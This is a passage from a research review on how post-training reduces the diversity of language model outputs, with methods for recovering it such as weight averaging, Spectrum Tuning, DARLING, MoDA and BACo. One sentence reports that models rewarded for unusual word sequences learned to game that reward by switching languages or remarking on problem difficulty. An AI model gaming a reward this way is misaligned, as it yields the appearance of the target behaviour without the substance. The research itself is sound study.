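The story-writing results also show how much quality improved as variety fell. The base model's 16 answers to a prompt contained the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. When GPT-4.1 mini compared single stories, it preferred those models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half its comparisons. These win rates don't measure how similar a model's stories are to each other, which, as with West and Potts's poems, a reader notices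 only after reading several.

### Mistakes removed and correct answers lost

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all the answers and then among only the correct ones, where any remaining loss is real narrowing.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
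| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Why answers became less varied depends heavily on the task. On HumanEval, most of the lost variety was mistakes that training removed, while on IFEval most of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike. These shares are approximate, because similarity among correct answers can be measured only when a prompt has at least two. The base model's figure therefore leaves out problems it solved only once or never, which are probably the harder ones.

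The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and choosing the most common one. On GSM8K, doing this with 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but voting also helps little when the 16 answers are nearly identical.

### The effect of the chat format

A chat template marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun and colleagues, 2025) links this format to the loss of variety. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that an assistant-like opening made even base models converge. The template could cue a narrow style that the model learned in post-training, so the format and the weights may both contribute.

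Suppressing Think's reasoning doesn't test this explanation, because the chat template is separate from the written reasoning. Shapira and colleagues' games offer some indirect evidence. Base models still predicted people's decisions better than their post-trained versions in most comparisons where both received plain text. The template therefore can't explain every loss from post-training, though predicting decisions is a different ability from giving varied answers.

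### Why studies blame different stages

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) was an early paper comparing SFT and RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as finding that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts. The second kind of loss appears when a model uses the same style or structure for unrelated requests. But comparing RLHF with SFT can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

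Other studies that Karouzos and colleagues cite attribute the narrowing in stories to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward stage, and in reasoning to SFT. These findings can all be correct for the models studied. The two Olmo 3 lines suggest that a broad SFT dataset leaves more variety for DPO to remove.

The choice of baseline can also change which stage looks more harmful. Measured against the base model, Instruct lost 38 points by the end of SFT and another 23 during DPO, so SFT looks worse. Measured against the 62 points that remained after SFT, DPO's loss was 37%, which makes the two stages look almost equally harmful. Instruct's SFT started from a different model, though, and increased variety compared with that one.

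Measures of diversity can change in opposite directions. On story writing, Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that post-training had made the stories more diverse.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured diversity by giving a base model several answers to the same prompt and testing how well it could predict the next one. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score also accounts for how plausible each answer is, so random text doesn't count as diverse. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this score fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. Karouzos and colleagues found a small recovery during the last stage of Think, but they used a different model, data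 and measure.

Khoriaty and colleagues also used a different sampling temperature (1.0) from Karouzos and colleagues (0.6). This difference alone can change which stage appears to cause the narrowing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a prompt has six possible answers. The base model gives all six equally often, the SFT model gives one of them 60% of the time and each of the others 8%, and the DPO model gives that same answer 90% of the time and each of the others 2%. The table shows the chance that two answers from the same model differ.

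| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 83% | 83% |
| After SFT | 61% | 27% |
| After DPO | 19% | 2% |

At a temperature of 1.0, SFT removes about 23 points of variety and DPO removes 42, so DPO looks like the main cause. At 0.6, SFT removes 56 points and DPO 25. The models are the same at both temperatures, but the lower one amplifies the SFT model's mild preference for certain outputs, which leaves less variety for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model to keep the comparison even, although the recommended setting for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0.

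## Whether the loss can be avoided without giving up the gains

A single model that matched an assistant's benchmark scores and was as unpredictable as the assistant's base model would refute a strict trade-off. Repeated failure to build such a model would only suggest that the conflict is real. Suppose a base model scores 40 on a benchmark and 90 on a test of randomness, and its assistant version scores 70 and 30. A model that scored 70 and 90 would be a counterexample for that pair of tests. A model that scored 70 and 60 would show only that half of the loss was avoidable.

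Partial successes need careful interpretation. RL-Zero kept most of its base model's diversity but learned far less than an assistant does. In mathematics, BBG, the remedy for overtraining, came closer to avoiding the loss while keeping the gains. Many studies compare their models only with the assistant, not the base model.

### Averaging the weights from before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that the alignment tax should include the loss of calibration. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 40% of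 the time has an ECE of 0.5.

In seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions had much higher expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, than the base versions. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning, ECE was 0.02 to 0.07 for the base versions and 0.33 to 0.66 for the tuned ones. Accuracy changed by no more than three points in either direction, so the models had become much more confident without becoming much more accurate.

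They remedy this by averaging the weights of the two versions, where λ is again the instruct model's share. The main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but plain averaging gave nearly the same scores. Neither method needs any training. The table compares some of the merged models with the two original models. The last column covers the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark.

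| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, λ = 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruct | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 49.4% | 0.04 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, λ = 0.8 | 50.6% | 0.31 | 75.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruct | 47.8% | 0.48 | 80.6% | 63.1% |
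| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 32.7% | 0.06 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, λ = 0.8 | 37.6% | 0.06 | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 37.7% | 0.19 | 73.0% | 19.9% |

Both merged Gemma models are more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent. The merged Llama model is within 0.2 points of its instruct parent's accuracy and matches its base parent's calibration. So accuracy and calibration on this test do not always trade off against each other.

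On multiple-choice questions, raising the temperature can improve calibration without changing accuracy, because it lowers a model's confidence but doesn't change which option it ranks first. An unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and calibration was therefore never very plausible for these questions. Hu and colleagues reply that adjusting the temperature requires labelled questions for each task and can't raise accuracy or improve open-ended writing.

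Gains in instruction following are harder to keep while recovering calibration. At λ = 0.4, the 12B Gemma model recovered 62% of the lost calibration but kept only 37% of the gain on IFEval. The 27B model at λ = 0.8 kept 92% of the IFEval gain and 97% of the gain in mathematics, but recovered only 38% of the lost calibration. The merged Llama model scored less than half as high as its parent on IFEval.

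Averaging also helped with two abilities closer to those that West and Potts tested. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many different ideas a model gives in response to open-ended requests, some merged versions of Gemma 3 12B had a better combination of variety and quality than linear interpolation between the parent models would give. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the way groups of people answer questions, the best merged model scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruct model.

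However, averaging undoes some safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text on which higher scores are safer, instruction tuning raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 43.2 to 86.4. Moving a tenth of the way back to the base model (λ = 0.9) lowered it to 58.2, removing about two thirds of the gain. All nine merged versions of Qwen2.5 7B scored slightly below their base on this test, although Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as its publicly available base.

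### Training on spreads of answers

Averaging can only mix what the two parents already have. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained base models directly on tasks with many acceptable answers. They distinguish three abilities that such tasks need:

- **In-context steerability:** using new information in the prompt to change the probabilities of answers, for instance predicting one person's next survey answer from that person's earlier ones.
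- **Valid output coverage:** producing many different answers that all meet the request.
- **Distributional alignment:** giving each answer as often as a target distribution does.

Researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on a collection of more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, personal preferences and random draws. On steerability, the developers' own instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On eight ordinary capability tests, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. Instruct models can still learn a task from examples in the prompt, but those examples seem less able to override the models' prior expectations.

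Spectrum Tuning puts a description of a task in the prompt, followed by several answers drawn from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict each answer but not the description or the questions. Training penalises overconfidence with the same logarithmic penalty as the Psych-201 scores. The model therefore does best on the first answer by matching its probabilities to how often the source gives each answer. It can predict later answers better by learning from the earlier ones, which trains steerability. The model trains on the data only once, to avoid memorising particular answers.

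The next table averages results over the three model families. For the first two rows, each model wrote 100 answers to each of 22 requests that a program could check. The last row shows the distance from target distributions, and zero means a perfect match.

| Test | Base | Instruct | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
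| Distance from target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The tuned models usually matched their base models on steerability, so they recovered all three abilities. They also kept one benefit of instruction tuning. When given only a description, they produced valid answers more than 60% of the time, compared with under 20% for the base models and over 70% for the instruct models.

The data mattered as well as the format. When Sorensen and colleagues used the same format to train models on tasks with one correct answer, the models averaged 12.7 different valid answers from a description alone. Models trained on an equal amount of Spectrum Tuning data averaged 21.8. This supports the view that training on examples with a single right answer contributes to the narrowing.

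Spectrum Tuning doesn't show that the loss can be avoided without giving up the gains, because its models scored about as well as their base models on general benchmarks and worse than the instruct models. In a test with human judges, the tuned Gemma model gave more distinct, valid answers to NoveltyBench requests than either the base or the instruct model. On another set of requests, with requirements such as "in five words", it often ignored the instructions and did no better than the base model. Sorensen and colleagues say that giving one best chat answer and covering a distribution may conflict so deeply that users will need separate models. Their experiments don't establish this, because the researchers trained on distributions instead of chat and did not try to match an instruct model's scores.

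Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can also correct a model's diversity if the training examples come from the population the model should imitate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two answers to the same prompt match. If a population is split 70/30 between two answers, two people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that gives one of those answers 95% of the time agrees with itself 90.5% of the time, which is 1.56 times the human rate. A ratio above one means too little diversity, and a ratio below one too much.

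One study fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on small datasets, however, could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to it, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before recovering. On programming problems, where variety was measured by the similarity between programs, two models began with too little variety and two with too much. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

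A model that reversed the 70/30 split would also have a ratio of exactly one, so that ratio doesn't mean the model gives the right answers. The three experiments also measure diversity instead of benchmark scores. Like Centaur's success at predicting people, they show that further training can restore a spread of answers, but not that an assistant can keep its other gains through that training.

### Rewarding variety and quality together

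Reinforcement learning narrows a model partly because the reward for an answer ignores what the model's other answers say. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed this with a method called DARLING. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and

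reward = quality × diversity.

Suppose five of eight jokes use the same pun and have a quality of 0.8, while each of the other three differs from every other joke. Each pun differs from three of the seven other jokes, so its reward is 0.8 × 3/7, or about 0.34. An unusual joke gets a high reward only if it is also good. If its quality is 0.7, its reward is 0.7, but if its quality is 0.1, its reward is 0.1.

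The table compares DARLING with GRPO that rewards quality alone. Both started from Meta's instruct models. The win rates are based on another language model's judgments, and the last column comes from NoveltyBench.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Creative writing win rate | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| With GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
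| With DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| With GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| With DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

At both sizes, judged quality rose substantially without any loss of variety. But the starting models had already been through post-training, so matching their variety is easier than matching a base model's. These benchmarks also measure a judge's preferences rather than knowledge or reasoning.

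DARLING's mathematics experiments start from base models. Qwen3 4B solved 14.3% of problems on a single attempt and 50.2% within 128 attempts, averaged over four competitions. GRPO raised these figures to 23.4% and 53.4%, and DARLING raised them to 26.9% and 61.0%. DARLING beat GRPO on single attempts and the base model on 128, which refutes a strict trade-off between single-attempt accuracy and coverage, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. However, ordinary GRPO had not lowered average coverage in this experiment, so there was little loss to repair. With the 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING led GRPO by 1.9 points on one attempt and 10.2 points on 128.

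The measure of variety matters. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the mathematics models learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, and their accuracy on a single attempt fell below GRPO's.

DARLING looks worse on knowledge benchmarks. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and tested the model on seven general benchmarks. With DARLING's original source of prompts, the average score only fell from 62.9% to 62.7%, but MMLU fell from 82% to 55% while HellaSwag, a common-sense test, rose from 48.4% to 68.8%. The paper tested DARLING as a competitor to its own method, and better settings might have avoided the drop in MMLU.

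Their method, MoDA, gives the model six numbered roles through instructions such as "You are role 3". Each role answers the same prompt, and the model earns a reward for making each answer different from the nearest of the other five:

reward = quality + gate × distance to the nearest other answer − penalties.

The gate equals one if the answer reaches a quality threshold and zero otherwise. The threshold depends on how well the starting model answered the same prompt, so it can be higher for an easy prompt than for a hard one. The penalties discourage excessive length, language switching and formatting tricks. A user who wants one conventional answer leaves out the role.

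Without roles, and with step-by-step reasoning switched off, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's average on the seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2%. With roles, it raised the average distance between answers to new open-ended requests from 0.13 to 0.48. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before.

The benchmark average overstates the method's benefit, because HellaSwag and TruthfulQA account for 83% of the gain, while scores on MMLU and IFEval each fell by one or two points. With reasoning switched on, the average rose by only one point, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports gains for Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B, but the Llama model started at 16% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, so some of its improvement probably came from putting answers in the expected format.

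Even so, MoDA shows that one set of weights can serve as both a conventional assistant and a more varied writer, depending on the prompt. This refutes a strict trade-off, under which no single model could do both. But MoDA, like DARLING in its open-ended tests, was compared with a model that had already been post-trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original base model's variety it recovered.

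### Learning when to write like a base model

Another approach uses the base model for only part of each answer. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* describes BACo, which switches between a base model and its aligned version token by token. In one version, the aligned model generates punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, the base model is used whenever its most likely next token has a probability below a chosen threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. Raising the threshold means the base model generates more of the text, so a user can adjust the balance between the two models for each task.

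With Llama 3 8B and Olmo 2 7B, the best version improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that needed no training. But it requires keeping two models in memory, and it works only if the developer has released the base version.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) used BACo to produce 12,000 training examples, marked the passages that came from the base model, and fine-tuned aligned models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on the result. Each fine-tuned model inserts the markers itself and shifts towards a base model's style between them, so a user needs only one model.

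Human judges compared sets of five short stories from the tuned Llama 3.1 8B with sets from its instruct version. They found the tuned model's sets more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the difference in diversity was small enough to be chance. The judges disagreed so much about quality that Sahu and colleagues relied on automatic scores for it. A reward model trained on human writing preferences rated the tuned Llama model higher (6.65 against 5.93 out of ten), but another language model rated its stories less relevant to the prompt (3.39 against 3.99 out of five). For Qwen3 32B, all the quality scores fell after tuning.

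The benchmark evidence is limited to mathematics and one model, Qwen3 8B. Before any further reinforcement learning, the tuned model scored 42.4% on MATH, up from 37.4%, and 42.8% on AMC, a competition benchmark, down from 43.2%. After both versions had the same reinforcement learning, the tuned one led by 5 points on MATH and 4 on AMC. The tuned model's greater variety may have given it more approaches to learn from during that training.

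The study also casts some doubt on BACo, whose stories varied less in meaning than the instruct model's, by one measure, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. BACo's benefits may depend on the models and the kind of writing.

### Back to random numbers, games and poems

The main results of these studies are on surveys, stories, mathematics and open-ended requests, not the three kinds of task that West and Potts used. The closest match to those tasks is a test by Sorensen and colleagues in which models gave the probabilities of random draws from an urn. The distances from the correct distribution were as follows.

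| Model | Base | Instruct | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.032 |

Spectrum Tuning gave the best result in every model family, although its training data contained no urn tasks. Llama's instruct version also beat its base model, much as it did on the 70/30 split that Jang and colleagues tested. Sorensen and colleagues have released their models, including one built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base that West and Potts used, so a natural next step would be to test them on the games.

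Rewards for variety are less suited to random choice. If several answers are equally good, DARLING gives a higher reward to whichever is rarest in the group, which pushes their probabilities towards equality. That would help a model simulate a fair die, but if the task called for a 70/30 split, the reward would push the model towards 50/50 unless the quality score also reflected the stated odds.

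Another difficulty is that MoDA's answers could vary across roles but be predictable within each one. If the model always hid in the attic as role 1 and in the cellar as role 2, an opponent who knew the role would find it every time. Something outside the model would have to choose the role at random.

Poetry needs a separate test. The story judgements in *CreativeInstruct* show that training can make a set of answers seem more creative, but West and Potts's contests compared single poems. A fair rerun of those contests would also compare single poems, include the base model, and ask about both originality and pleasantness.

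### Using a base model or an outside source of chance

A developer can use separate models, with an assistant handling ordinary requests and a base model simulating survey respondents or supplying rough ideas. It helps to include a few examples in the base model's prompt, which greatly increased the number of different valid answers in the Spectrum Tuning tests. When no base model is available, verbalized sampling can recover some variety in the assistant's answers.

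For random choices, an outside source of randomness is simpler. Foster's models followed stated odds almost perfectly when they had a random-number tool, and a program can draw the number without a language model. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested verbalized rejection sampling, a method for models that can't run code. A program flips a fair coin and puts the result in the prompt, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects it, the program flips again.

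Suppose the target is heads 70% of the time. The model should accept every head and accept a tail with probability 3/7. Out of 100 fair flips, it would keep about 50 heads and 21 tails, which is a 70/30 split. The model still has to decide at random whether to keep each tail, but the coin supplies some of the randomness. If the model mistakenly accepted 60% of tails, the final share of heads would be 62.5%, not far from the target. If the target were 50/50, it should accept every flip.

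Xiao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 101 different odds. Averaged over four ways of wording the odds, its mean error fell from about 20 percentage points when it chose directly to 6 when it used the outside coin. Foster's models made smaller errors with a random-number tool, so a developer who can offer the tool has little reason to use the coin.
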